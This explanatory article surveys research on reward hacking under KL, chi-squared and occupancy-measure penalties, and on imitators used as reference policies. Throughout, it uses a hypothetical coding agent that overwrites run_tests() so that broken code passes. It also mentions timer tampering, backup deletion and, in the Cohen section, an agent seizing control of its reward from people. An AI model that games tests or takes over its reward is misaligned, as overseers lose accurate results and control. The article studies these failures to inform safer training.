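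Their fourth theorem gives the hopeful result that if V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then the true utility of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. The tails must be thinner than an exponential's, because with an exponential tail Z becomes infinite once β is small enough.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

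Random samples are unlikely to include the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that would score as high as possible under Starling. The best one scored 2.24, compared with a normal score of about 0.33, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it in 1% of responses would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats but would gain only about 0.02 in mean reward. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the researchers can't rule out more extreme scores.

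### What carries over to agents

A pass-or-fail reward has no tail, so neither the alarming theorem nor the hopeful one applies to the agent that overwrote the tests. That agent can gain at most 1 point, and it gains almost nothing when the KL divergence is near zero. He et al. contrast images with language tasks, where rewards are often verifiable, as they are for compiled code. A test result is both verifiable and bounded, but the break-even rule still gives cheating in 96% of runs on the impossible task.

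The hopeful theorem also doesn't apply here because it assumes the error is independent of the true utility. When the agent overwrites run_tests(), the error is 1 because the program doesn't work. Kwa and colleagues found that the obvious ways to weaken the independence assumption fail. They think dependence also explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall under heavy optimisation, even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

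The paper's counterexample has a normally distributed true utility and an error that averages zero at every level of utility. The error can be large when the true utility is between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise, so the highest scores come almost entirely from responses in that range with large positive errors. The paper gives the limiting utility as 0 and a direct calculation gives 1, but either way, selecting for ever higher scores stops improving the true utility.

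Kwa and colleagues expect that capping the KL divergence, or adjusting β to hold it at a target as Ziegler and colleagues did, would often leave true utility near zero. They imagine a model that can vary the quality of its answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme each hack is. Once its mean reward is already large, the model can raise the reward further without increasing the KL divergence by making its hacks more extreme and lowering the quality of its answers. The paper offers no proof or experiment for this toy-model argument.

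With a pass-or-fail reward, hacks can't become more extreme, so the policy can't make that trade. But 3 nats per run, the smallest cap that lets our agent pass the solvable task every time, also lets it cheat in 53% of runs on the impossible task.

The heavy-tailed case matters when an agent's reward has no natural upper limit. For example, if a developer rewards a coding agent in proportion to how much it speeds up a program, an agent that tampers with the timer could score a million-fold speed-up. In their forum post *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, Kwa and his co-authors argue that heavy tails are much more likely in open-ended environments that involve real-world outcomes.

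Limiting the reward for each run prevents the runaway effect, and researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip score changes to between −1 and 1. Limiting reward can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward, which has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

The post originally said it was impossible to distinguish a policy that cheats only rarely, but for enormous rewards, from the reference by watching its actions. A reader objected that training could hardly reinforce such runs without producing some of them, and that their huge scores would make them easy to spot. The authors changed "impossible" to "difficult", and said they were mainly worried about future training methods that might generalise to situations the agent never visited in training, or whose workings people couldn't observe.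 The objection seems right for today's methods, so reading the highest-scoring runs seems an easy precaution. With a pass-or-fail reward, however, scores don't help identify cheating, because a successful cheat gets the same score as an honest pass.

### Steeper penalties

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that, when rewards have a fixed maximum, a penalty based on the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the reference's is too weak. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons between the reference's outputs, and the number needed to judge a new policy reliably grows with the average ratio itself. If an agent always uses an exploit that has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, the average ratio is 10,000, but the KL divergence is only 9.2 nats. They propose a penalty based on the chi-squared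 divergence, which equals the average ratio minus 1.

In our example, suppose developers tune each penalty so that the agent passes the solvable task in 90% of runs, up from 5.1% for the reference. On the impossible task, the best policy then cheats in 14% of runs under the KL penalty and in 1.9% under the chi-squared penalty. The forum post suggests capping the ratio itself. A cap on the ratio for the whole run would limit cheating to 1.8% of runs, but the post proposes a cap for each action, and ratios multiply along a run. A cap of 1.1 on each token permits a ratio of almost 14,000 after 100 tokens.

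In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL as a limiting case and can give large ratios more weight. They prove that limiting a higher-order Rényi divergence also limits the gain in reward for many heavy-tailed rewards, though their proof doesn't cover power laws. They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, against a reward model whose scores they had raised to powers of 6 to 10 to create heavy tails. Under the KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The two scores moved together more closely under the higher-order Rényi penalties. Part of this improvement may come from a stronger penalty, because they kept the penalty coefficient β at 1 and a higher-order Rényi divergence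 is never smaller than the KL divergence.

Steeper penalties also bear harder on rare honest work, such as an ingenious repair that the reference finds in only 0.1% of runs.

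## Can nearly unchanged actions lead to very different outcomes?

Yes, a single short command can do a lot of damage, and small changes in an agent's actions at each step can lead it into situations that the reference policy rarely reaches. Some researchers therefore propose penalising changes in the situations an agent visits instead of changes in its actions.

### From actions to situations

KL divergence depends on how probable an action is under the reference policy, not on what the action does. Suppose two commands differ only in a file name, but one deletes an old log and the other deletes the project's only backup. If the reference policy runs each command in 1 of 10,000 runs, an agent that always runs the first diverges from the reference by at least 9.21 nats, and so does one that always runs the second.

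Small changes spread over many steps are harder to spot. Suppose an agent starts on a test copy of a database and takes 1,000 steps. At each step on the test copy, the reference has a 1 in 10,000 chance of connecting to the live database and staying there. The trained agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance but otherwise behaves just like the reference. With these invented numbers, the KL divergence is 0.0014 nats at each step before the switch and zero afterwards. Yet the trained agent ends up in the live database in 63% of runs, compared with 9.5% for the reference. The total KL over the run is 0.89 nats, slightly above the minimum required for any increase from 9.5% to 63%.

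The occupancy measure of a policy describes how often it visits each situation and takes each action there, over whole runs:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · average over runs of Σ γᵗ · [the agent is in situation s and takes action a at step t]

The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. If we weight all 1,000 steps equally instead, the live database accounts for 37% of the trained agent's occupancy in the database example and 5% of the reference's. Two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same average reward under any reward function.

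### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases a definition of reward hacking on this measure. A proxy reward must have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The idea is that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want for the behaviour they have in mind. When people drive normally, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But simulated self-driving cars rewarded for average speed learned to stop on a highway on-ramp, which sped up the highway traffic and left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

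This is a looser standard than the one by Skalse and colleagues, under which almost every proxy is hackable. It also fits the coding agent. If the reference again repairs the date code in 5% of runs and overwrites run_tests() in 0.1%, and each run counts as one action, the correlation between passing the tests and repairing the code is 0.99. An agent that always overwrites run_tests() earns a perfect proxy reward but a true reward of zero, below the reference's 5%.

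Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the true reward:

(gain in true reward) / σ ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in proxy reward) / σ′ − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

Both gains are relative to the reference, σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. The proxy minus r times the true reward then has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the mean of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the reference. So the rescaled proxy gain can exceed r times the rescaled true gain by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). The bound uses χ² because the correlation determines the variance of this difference, and χ² limits how far the mean can shift for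 a given variance.

The best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 repaired the code in 98% of runs and cheated in 2%. Its χ² is 18.6, and the bound guarantees repairs in at least 86% of runs. For the agent that always cheats, χ² is 999 and the guarantee drops to zero. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a tighter bound by subtracting the square of the rescaled proxy gain from χ². In this example, the tighter bound gives 98%, which exactly matches the policy's repair rate.

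Developers need to know r to use either bound, but r depends on the true reward, which they can't measure. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some environments no policy has a guaranteed gain, even though a better policy exists. The definition of reward hacking doesn't count cheating on the impossible task, where no program can pass. The reference always earns a true reward of zero there, so the correlation is undefined, and an agent that cheats in 96% of runs does no worse than the reference.

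### Averages that hide a shift

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on the average divergence between action distributions can't give a similar guarantee. The theorem covers KL, chi-squared and every other divergence in the same family, however the penalty is scaled. Their counterexample works much like the live database. In some runs the agent starts in a good situation, and at each step it moves with probability 1 − γ to a bad one that it can never leave. The proxy reward is higher in the bad situation than in the good one. In those runs, a policy that doubles the chance of moving raises the share of time spent in the bad situation from a half to about two-thirds.

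This policy's average KL is 0.0013 nats per step when γ is 0.99 and 0.00013 when γ is 0.999. Its gain in proxy reward per step barely changes, so for any fixed penalty there is a γ close enough to 1 for the bad policy to score higher. The proof fixes the penalty first and then picks such a γ.

This is consistent with the chain rule, by which the KL of a run is the sum of the KL over its steps. The factor 1 − γ in the theorem's formula turns the sum into an average. Without that factor, the discounted total is 0.13 nats at both values of γ. An occupancy measure is a summary of whole runs, so by the data-processing inequality the KL between two occupancy measures is at most the discounted total of the KL between the policies' actions. A cap on the total therefore limits how far the visited situations can shift.

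A fixed penalty per nat of KL is weaker than a cap on KL here. This agent earns proxy reward at every step, so its gain grows with the length of the run while its total KL stays the same.

Discounting can also hide departures from the reference policy. With γ = 0.99, a departure at step 1,000 has a weight of about 0.00004, so an exploit that adds 9.21 nats there raises the discounted KL total by only 0.0004. The exploit's reward shrinks by the same factor, but deleting a backup late does as much harm as deleting it early.

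### What the experiments found

Laidlaw and colleagues tested four combinations, KL and chi-squared applied to actions and to occupancy measures. Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure directly in a large environment, so they trained a second neural network, the discriminator, to tell the agent's situations and actions from the reference's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures, and the training program uses that estimate to adjust the reward. They used five environments:

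- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is a short commute.
- In pandemic control, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- In glucose control, the agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The proxy favours saving money on insulin, and the true reward measures the risk to health.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. If it stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered to it.
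- In the language-model case, Pythia-1.4B answers prompts. A reward model with 70 million parameters serves as the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best coefficient for each method. Higher is better throughout.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | Action KL | Action χ² | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² |
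|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action | same as action |

Every method prevented the collapse that occurred without a penalty. In the pandemic and glucose environments, occupancy penalties gave a real improvement on the reference policy, but action penalties did not. One policy in the glucose environment usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference, but the small reductions added up and the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

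Averaging doesn't explain why the action penalties did worse. Outside the language-model case, γ was always 0.99, so the average and the discounted total differ by a constant factor of 100, and the experiments covered a wide range of coefficients. In the glucose environment, the patient's health collapsed under a weak action KL penalty, and scores were around −600. At coefficients of 0.015 and above, scores were between −73 and −98, never better than the reference. The same amount of action KL seems to allow either a helpful change or a harmful one, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the harm also prevented the improvement.

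What the regularizer compared sometimes mattered more than which divergence it used. In the pandemic environment, when it compared only the situations visited and not the actions, KL reached −10.24 and chi-squared −10.68, both better than any result in the table's pandemic row.

For the language model, the KL and chi-squared medians differ by less than the spread between KL training runs, but chi-squared was more reliable. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the chi-squared models' answers to the reference policy's in 52% to 54% of comparisons across the five runs. With KL, the range was 12% to 54% because one run hacked the reward. These models wrote single answers without tools.

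All of these figures were obtained by using the true reward to choose the coefficient, which developers couldn't do in practice, as Liu and colleagues point out. They also found that the original discriminator had received too little training, and that the resulting policies still visited situations the reference never reaches. Training the discriminator for longer reduced these visits. Their own method trains a policy against the worst reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy. It did better than the original method in the worst case, and its true rewards were competitive, but they know of no principled way to choose r.

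### Chi-squared and heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty can fail when rewards have heavy tails, and they say this weakness remains when KL compares occupancy measures. Their theorem about distributions carries over in principle, but whether any policy can reach the required occupancy measure depends on the environment.

A cap on χ² only partly solves the problem. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz step, the gain in mean reward is at most the reward's standard deviation under the reference times √χ², so the cap limits the gain whenever the variance under the reference is finite. Many heavy-tailed distributions have finite variance, but some power laws don't. The table gives χ² for the two earlier examples of rare jackpots and adds a third. In all three, the policy gains about 10 points of mean reward.

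| Jackpot | Probability under the reference | Probability after training | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.036 | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00006 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00013 | 10 |

If million-point jackpots occur once in 100 billion runs, exploiting them takes ten times as much χ² as exploiting the thousand-point ones, even though the KL is far smaller. If they occur once in 100 million runs, both the χ² and the KL are smaller than for the thousand-point jackpots. If this second pattern continues to ever larger jackpots, the variance becomes infinite and a cap on χ² fails as well. The bound by Laidlaw and colleagues assumes finite variances because correlation is undefined without them.

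### What counts as a situation for a language model?

A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it. If the situation is defined as all of that text, it never repeats within a run. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, under this definition, the KL between occupancy measures in ordinary text generation equals the discounted total of the token-level KL. They expect the two to differ once agents use tools, partly because their proof needs a predictable environment. But if the text includes every tool's reply, the probabilities of those replies cancel, as they do in the chain rule, and the two remain equal. An occupancy penalty with KL would then be the same as an ordinary total KL penalty.

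χ² behaves differently over whole runs because the probability ratios multiply from token to token. Suppose training changes the wording slightly, with a χ² of 0.001 at each token, independently. After 20,000 tokens, the χ² of the run is about 480 million. Keeping it below 1 would require a χ² of less than 0.000035 per token, which leaves almost no room to learn.

Someone would therefore have to choose a shorter description of the situation, such as which files exist, which machine the agent is using and whether the tests are intact. Damage that the description doesn't record adds very little to the KL between occupancy measures. Suppose an agent always deletes the backup halfway through a 20,000-step run, the reference does so in 1 run in 10,000, and all steps are weighted equally. If the description doesn't record whether the backup exists, the deletion takes up one step in 20,000 and adds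 about 0.0004 nats to the KL. If the description does record this, the agent spends half its time in a situation that the reference almost never sees, and the KL is about 4.3 nats.

The ratios would also be hard to estimate. Liu and colleagues prove that the discriminator's average error shrinks at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of samples, down to a fixed floor, so halving it could take 16 times as much data. The average is taken over situations the reference policy encounters, where exploits are assumed to be rare. In the pandemic and glucose environments, their discriminator detected no situations outside the reference's range, and they couldn't tell whether none existed or the network had missed them. Neither group tested an occupancy penalty on a language model that uses tools.

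### Instability after tool calls

Microsoft's blog post *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) gives some evidence about real tool use, from a small experiment that trained an unnamed open-weight language model. The team measured the size of the log ratio between the trained and reference probabilities at each token. They tracked its 95th percentile, the value that only the largest 5% exceed. This figure stayed level or fell during training where the model was working only from text, but rose steadily after tool calls. It rose much less when the team restricted what the tools could return.

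The post attributes this to tool replies, which put the model into contexts where the reference gives low probability to what the trained model does. Training updates there depend on ratios with small denominators, so a few tokens dominate them. The variance of the updates grows with the average squared ratio, which is χ² plus 1 when averaged over the reference's outputs. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The post also reports the same failure in large production runs but gives no measurements from them.

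It also reports that overall KL remained stable while the extreme ratios grew, but it gives no KL figures. This is plausible. If KL starts at 0.001 nats for every token and rises to 0.01 for the 1% of tokens that follow a tool call, the overall average rises by only 9%. Developers who track only overall KL could miss such a change, which is why Microsoft recommends tracking the tokens after tool calls separately.

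The post is about unstable training, which it treats as a separate failure from reward hacking. Its "reference policy" may also not be the frozen model used in a KL penalty, because the ratios in training updates usually compare the current policy with the recent version that produced the data. The experiment therefore suggests where an agent's behaviour changes most, but it doesn't measure whether the agent cheats there.

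## Is a model that imitates trusted people a safe reference?

A model that imitates trusted people is not a safe reference by itself. It gives some probability to actions those people would never take, and reinforcement learning can make an agent take such actions regularly while staying fairly close to the model in KL terms. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised imitator and report a small experiment in which a real language model showed a similar weakness. They also describe a more cautious imitator that would restore the protection, but nobody yet knows how to build it. The abstract of their peer-reviewed version, published in July 2025, makes the same claims.

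"Trusted" here means only that the developers trust the people to avoid certain bad outcomes, such as overwriting a test function. We assume the people never cheat. Real training text does contain cheating, but that is a separate problem.

### What imitation training leaves open

Imitation training raises the probability that the model gives to each token that people actually wrote next, which amounts to minimising KL(people, imitator), an average over what people write. The KL penalty limits KL(agent, imitator), an average over what the agent writes. What the developers care about is KL(agent, people). Splitting its log ratio in two shows how it relates to the penalty:

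KL(agent, people) = KL(agent, imitator) + average over the agent's runs of ln( imitator / people )

The last term measures how much the imitator overestimates the probability that people would do what the agent does. Imitation training brings the same log ratio close to zero, but only on average over people's runs. An agent trained for reward may end up mostly in runs that people never produce, where imitation training puts almost no limit on the ratio.

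Suppose people never overwrite run_tests(), and the imitator overwrites it in 1 run in 10,000 but otherwise matches them perfectly. Then KL(people, imitator) is only 0.0001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do. Cohen and colleagues use the same two-outcome construction to prove their first proposition. For any ε > 0, both the agent and the people can be within ε of the imitator while the agent's divergence from the people is infinite.

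An agent that cheats once in 10,000 runs might do little harm, even if its divergence is infinite. The more practical problem is that large overestimates of the probability of cheating barely affect the imitator's training but greatly reduce the divergence of an agent that always cheats.

| The imitator overwrites run_tests() in | KL(people, imitator) | KL(agent, imitator) if the agent always does it |
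|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 nats | 13.8 nats |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 0.0001 nats | 9.2 nats |
| 1 run in 100 | 0.01 nats | 4.6 nats |

The data also does little to correct an error of this size. If 1,000 recorded runs contain no cheating, an imitator that cheats in 1 of every 10,000 runs assigns them about 90% of the probability that a perfect imitator would.

Training the imitator to minimize the opposite divergence, KL(imitator, people), wouldn't solve the problem. If people cheated in one run in a billion and the imitator in one in 10,000, this divergence would still be only about 0.001 nats. It would also be harder to train on. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026), which treats learning in this direction as a separate statistical problem, assumes that the learner gets no feedback about situations that its training runs never visited. To guarantee a limit on KL(agent,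 people), developers would need a limit on how much the imitator overestimates the probability of every possible run.

### A situation without precedent

Cohen and colleagues ask how large the overestimate can be for an imitator that reasons as carefully as possible. This imitator uses Bayesian prediction. It starts with a set of weighted hypotheses about how people act, each of which is a computer program that gives probabilities for the next action. Whenever a person acts, the imitator multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities. The theorem uses a version called Solomonoff induction, in which the set contains every possible program and a program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.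 No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly.

A hypothesis that has predicted people well has an altered copy that predicts exactly the same actions until some event first happens, and from then on predicts that people will do whatever earns the most reward. If the event is the clock reading 2027, and all the imitator's data date from 2026 or earlier, the two hypotheses have made identical predictions so far, and no amount of such data can change the ratio of their weights. If the alteration takes 60 extra bits of code (an invented figure), the copy has 2⁻⁶⁰ times the weight of the original. Every hypothesis has a copy like this, so the copies together hold at least 2⁻⁶⁰ of the total weight. Once the event happens, the imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2⁻⁶⁰ times the probability that the reward-maximising policy gives it.

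The hypothesis that trusted people will start maximising reward in 2027 is implausible, and the imitator assigns it almost no weight. But the KL bound depends on the logarithm of that weight. If the weight is 2^-60, an agent that maximises reward from 2027 for the rest of its life diverges from the imitator by a total of at most 60 × ln 2, or about 42 nats.

Theorem 1 states the general result. Let U be a goal that scores the agent's life from 0 to 1, let E be an event that happens for the first time now, and let x be the history so far. For any score v below the best achievable one, some policy π has an expected score above v and satisfies

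KL(π, ξ) < Δ · ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(x)) + d

ξ is the imitator, and ξ(x) is the probability it assigned to the history. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something. The constant d covers the code for searching through possible plans and updating probabilities. The expected score uses ξ's predictions of how the environment will respond, and the KL is the worst case over those responses.

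The paper gives the limit as Δ divided by log 2, which is exact if the logarithms have base 2 and the KL is in bits. Its proof shows that the imitator gives every sequence of actions more than 2^−Δ times the probability that π gives it, so the log ratio is below Δ bits, which is Δ · ln 2, or 0.69Δ, nats. With natural logarithms, the printed formula gives 1.44Δ nats, which is valid but about twice as large as necessary.

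The term K(v · ξ(x)) appears because the program that searches for a good plan needs a stopping condition. The term stays small because v can be any convenient number close to the best score. Even if the history has a probability of 2^−1,000,000, writing v · ξ(x) with v within 1% of the best score takes about 7 bits for the leading digits, about 20 for the exponent, and a few more to mark where each part ends.

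The formula doesn't include the amount of training data, the length of the agent's remaining life or how well the people behaved, so even an imitator trained on far more data leaves the agent this much room once something simple and new happens. The complexity of the agent's behaviour doesn't matter either, because "do whatever maximises this score" is a short program even when the resulting plan is complicated. Cohen and colleagues worry most about a setting in which an agent can get the maximum reward for ever only by taking control of the reward from the people who set it.

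### How tight a limit would have to be

The paper describes d as small but gives no figure. If the whole addition took 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of text, the theorem would imply that a near-optimal policy needs at most 693 nats of KL. That limit is far above the 10 or 20 nats that the researchers allowed in their experiment. A near-optimal policy might need less than 20 nats, so a cap of 20 could still fail, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

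A looser limit of 0.001 nats per token, however, reaches 693 nats after 693,000 tokens, or about 35 runs of 20,000 tokens. The theorem concerns an agent that runs continuously without restarting, so it applies most directly to an agent that carries its history from one task to the next under a total limit that grows with the number of tokens.

Such an agent can imitate the reference exactly, with zero KL, until something new and simple happens, and then use its whole budget. By the second proposition, there will always be another such opportunity. As time passes, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof only needs events that mark the time. "Step 10ⁿ has arrived" is always new when it happens, and specifying it takes roughly as many bits as it takes to write n. Between the millionth step and the trillionth,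 n doubles from 6 to 12, which adds about one bit, or 0.69 nats. A KL cap that was safe for an imitator with a million steps of data could therefore rise by less than a nat after a million times more data.

The proposition doesn't limit how long the agent would have to wait, and the simplest future event may lie beyond any realistic lifetime. If the event is reaching the next power of ten, the wait is at most nine times the agent's present age. In practice, new situations arise sooner. The paper gives the example of self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The theorem can't settle whether, or by how much, a real neural network becomes less sure of people's behaviour in such cases, so that has to be tested empirically.

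### Total variation distance would be worse

Despite these problems, Cohen and colleagues do not consider KL the wrong measure. They compare it with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. They prove that under a cap on this distance, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximise the expected reward, which are the actions designers have reason to fear. This holds even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people.

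Total variation distance ignores how rare an action was under the reference. A cap of 0.05 lets an agent raise an action's frequency from 50% of runs to 55%, or from 0% to 5%. The first change has a KL of 0.005 nats and the second has an infinite KL. Raising the frequency from 1 run in 10,000 by the same five percentage points has a KL of 0.26 nats, about 50 times that of the increase from 50%. The protection from a KL limit therefore depends on how accurately the reference estimates what people would never do.

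### The teacher who stopped talking

The experiment used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, as both the reference and part of the environment. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, DistilBERT, a small model, scored the reply's sentiment from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the agent received that score as reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. A cheerful student is a plausible sign of a good teacher in ordinary conversations, but we wouldn't want an agent to maximise cheerfulness without regard for anything else.

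The researchers first tried the standard method, a constant penalty per nat of KL, but found no setting that worked. When the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They then built a hard limit on KL into the network. One of its outputs sets the fraction of the remaining KL budget to use on the next token, and the program blends the trained probabilities with Mixtral's own so that the KL matches that amount. The budget rose from zero to its final value, 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, over the first half of training.

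With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then replied with nothing, which DistilBERT scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty exchanges use few tokens, so many more fit into a conversation. To use invented figures, if an ordinary exchange takes 50 tokens and an empty one takes 8, then 256 tokens hold five ordinary exchanges worth at most 5 points, or 32 empty ones worth 16. The agent also replaced double line spacing with single spacing, which made room for still more exchanges. With 10 nats, it couldn't switch the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used almost all of its budget trying to establish silence, with moderate success.

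The agent could use most of its KL at the start because Mixtral predicted more empty replies once the transcript contained several. The KL from changing the spacing was also roughly one-off. Similarly, the policy in the proof of Theorem 1 diverges once, when it switches to the new behaviour, and hardly at all afterwards.

GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then judged pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first policy in each pair. The 95% confidence intervals are at most ±5.1 percentage points.

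| Pair | First judged "better" | First judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The researchers also trained the agents further on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets, which halved the average KL per token. This did not make the agents behave more like Mixtral. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, since the longer conversations contained more text after the switch. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens has the same average KL per token as 10 nats over 256, but it led the teacher to give more empty replies.

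### What the experiment supports

Cohen and colleagues think the result arose because Mixtral, the imitator, overestimates how likely a teacher is to stay silent. They doubt that a real teacher would repeatedly answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even 1 conversation in 22,026, the rate that corresponds to 10 nats. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates, even though it was within 10 nats of Mixtral.

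This is a guess, as they acknowledge, and there are two reasons to doubt it. The figure of 1 in 22,026 applies to behaviour that occurs in every run, but the 10-nat agents went silent only part of the time. If an agent went silent in half of its conversations, silence alone would put it more than 10 nats from real teachers only if they went silent in fewer than about 1 in 2 billion conversations. Mixtral also learned from many kinds of text, which may include worksheets and scripts with the lines left blank, so silent teachers may be more common in its training data than in classrooms.

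The experiment shows a trained agent steering a predictive model into a simple pattern that the model then continues, for a small total KL. It doesn't test whether near-optimal behaviour has a short description because it is optimal, which the theorem relies on. Silence is simple whatever the reward, and it happened to score well under this one. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that present systems are too weak to show the theorised failure exactly. The experiment was also small, with one environment, no tools and seven training runs. The researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because its agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others.

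A reader on the forum LessWrong replied to Cohen and colleagues by comparing the result to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. The reader suggested penalising departures at several scales, so that a high-level summary of the conversation would have to look normal as well as each token. By the data-processing inequality, a summary can't have a larger KL divergence than the full text if both use the same reference. A penalty on summaries could therefore add protection only with a different reference that estimated the probability of summaries better than Mixtral estimates that of long transcripts.

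The danger comes more from optimising against the imitator than from the imitator itself. Someone who only samples from a model that cheats once in 10,000 runs will see cheating at that rate. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), a later article by two of the paper's authors, defends imitation on its own. It examines six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would pose an extinction risk to humanity, and explains why Cohen and Hutter think each is wrong.

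### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), is a reference that never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do. As before, the imitator keeps weighted hypotheses about people, but instead of averaging them, it selects those with the most weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person to decide and learns from the answer.

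Suppose that three hypotheses remain for our coding agent's next action. (The numbers are invented.)

| Next action | Hypothesis A (weight 60%) | Hypothesis B (30%) | Hypothesis C (10%) | Weighted average | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the date code | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.665 | 0.60 |
| Look at another file | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Overwrite run_tests() | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0 |
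| Ask a person | | | | 0 | 0.10 |

If the reference is the weighted average, an agent can overwrite the tests every time at a KL of 5.3 nats. If the reference is the column of lowest values, the same behaviour has an infinite KL. With this second reference, the agent's uncertainty about what people would do leads it to ask questions instead of giving it room for exploits.

The guarantee follows from the split of KL(agent, people) given earlier. If the true description of the people is among the selected hypotheses, the lowest probability those hypotheses give an action can't exceed the people's own probability for it. The log ratio of imitator to people is then never positive, so KL(agent, people) is at most KL(agent, imitator). Any KL budget that holds against this imitator therefore also holds against the people, and the event bound applies with the people's rate of cheating in place of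 the imitator's. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

A parameter α determines how many hypotheses the imitator selects. The imitator ranks them by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the true hypothesis's starting weight, the true hypothesis stays selected forever with probability at least 1 − δ. For a starting weight of one in a million and a tolerated failure rate of 1%, α has to be below 10⁻⁸. Developers don't know the true hypothesis's starting weight, so they would have to estimate it and leave a margin.

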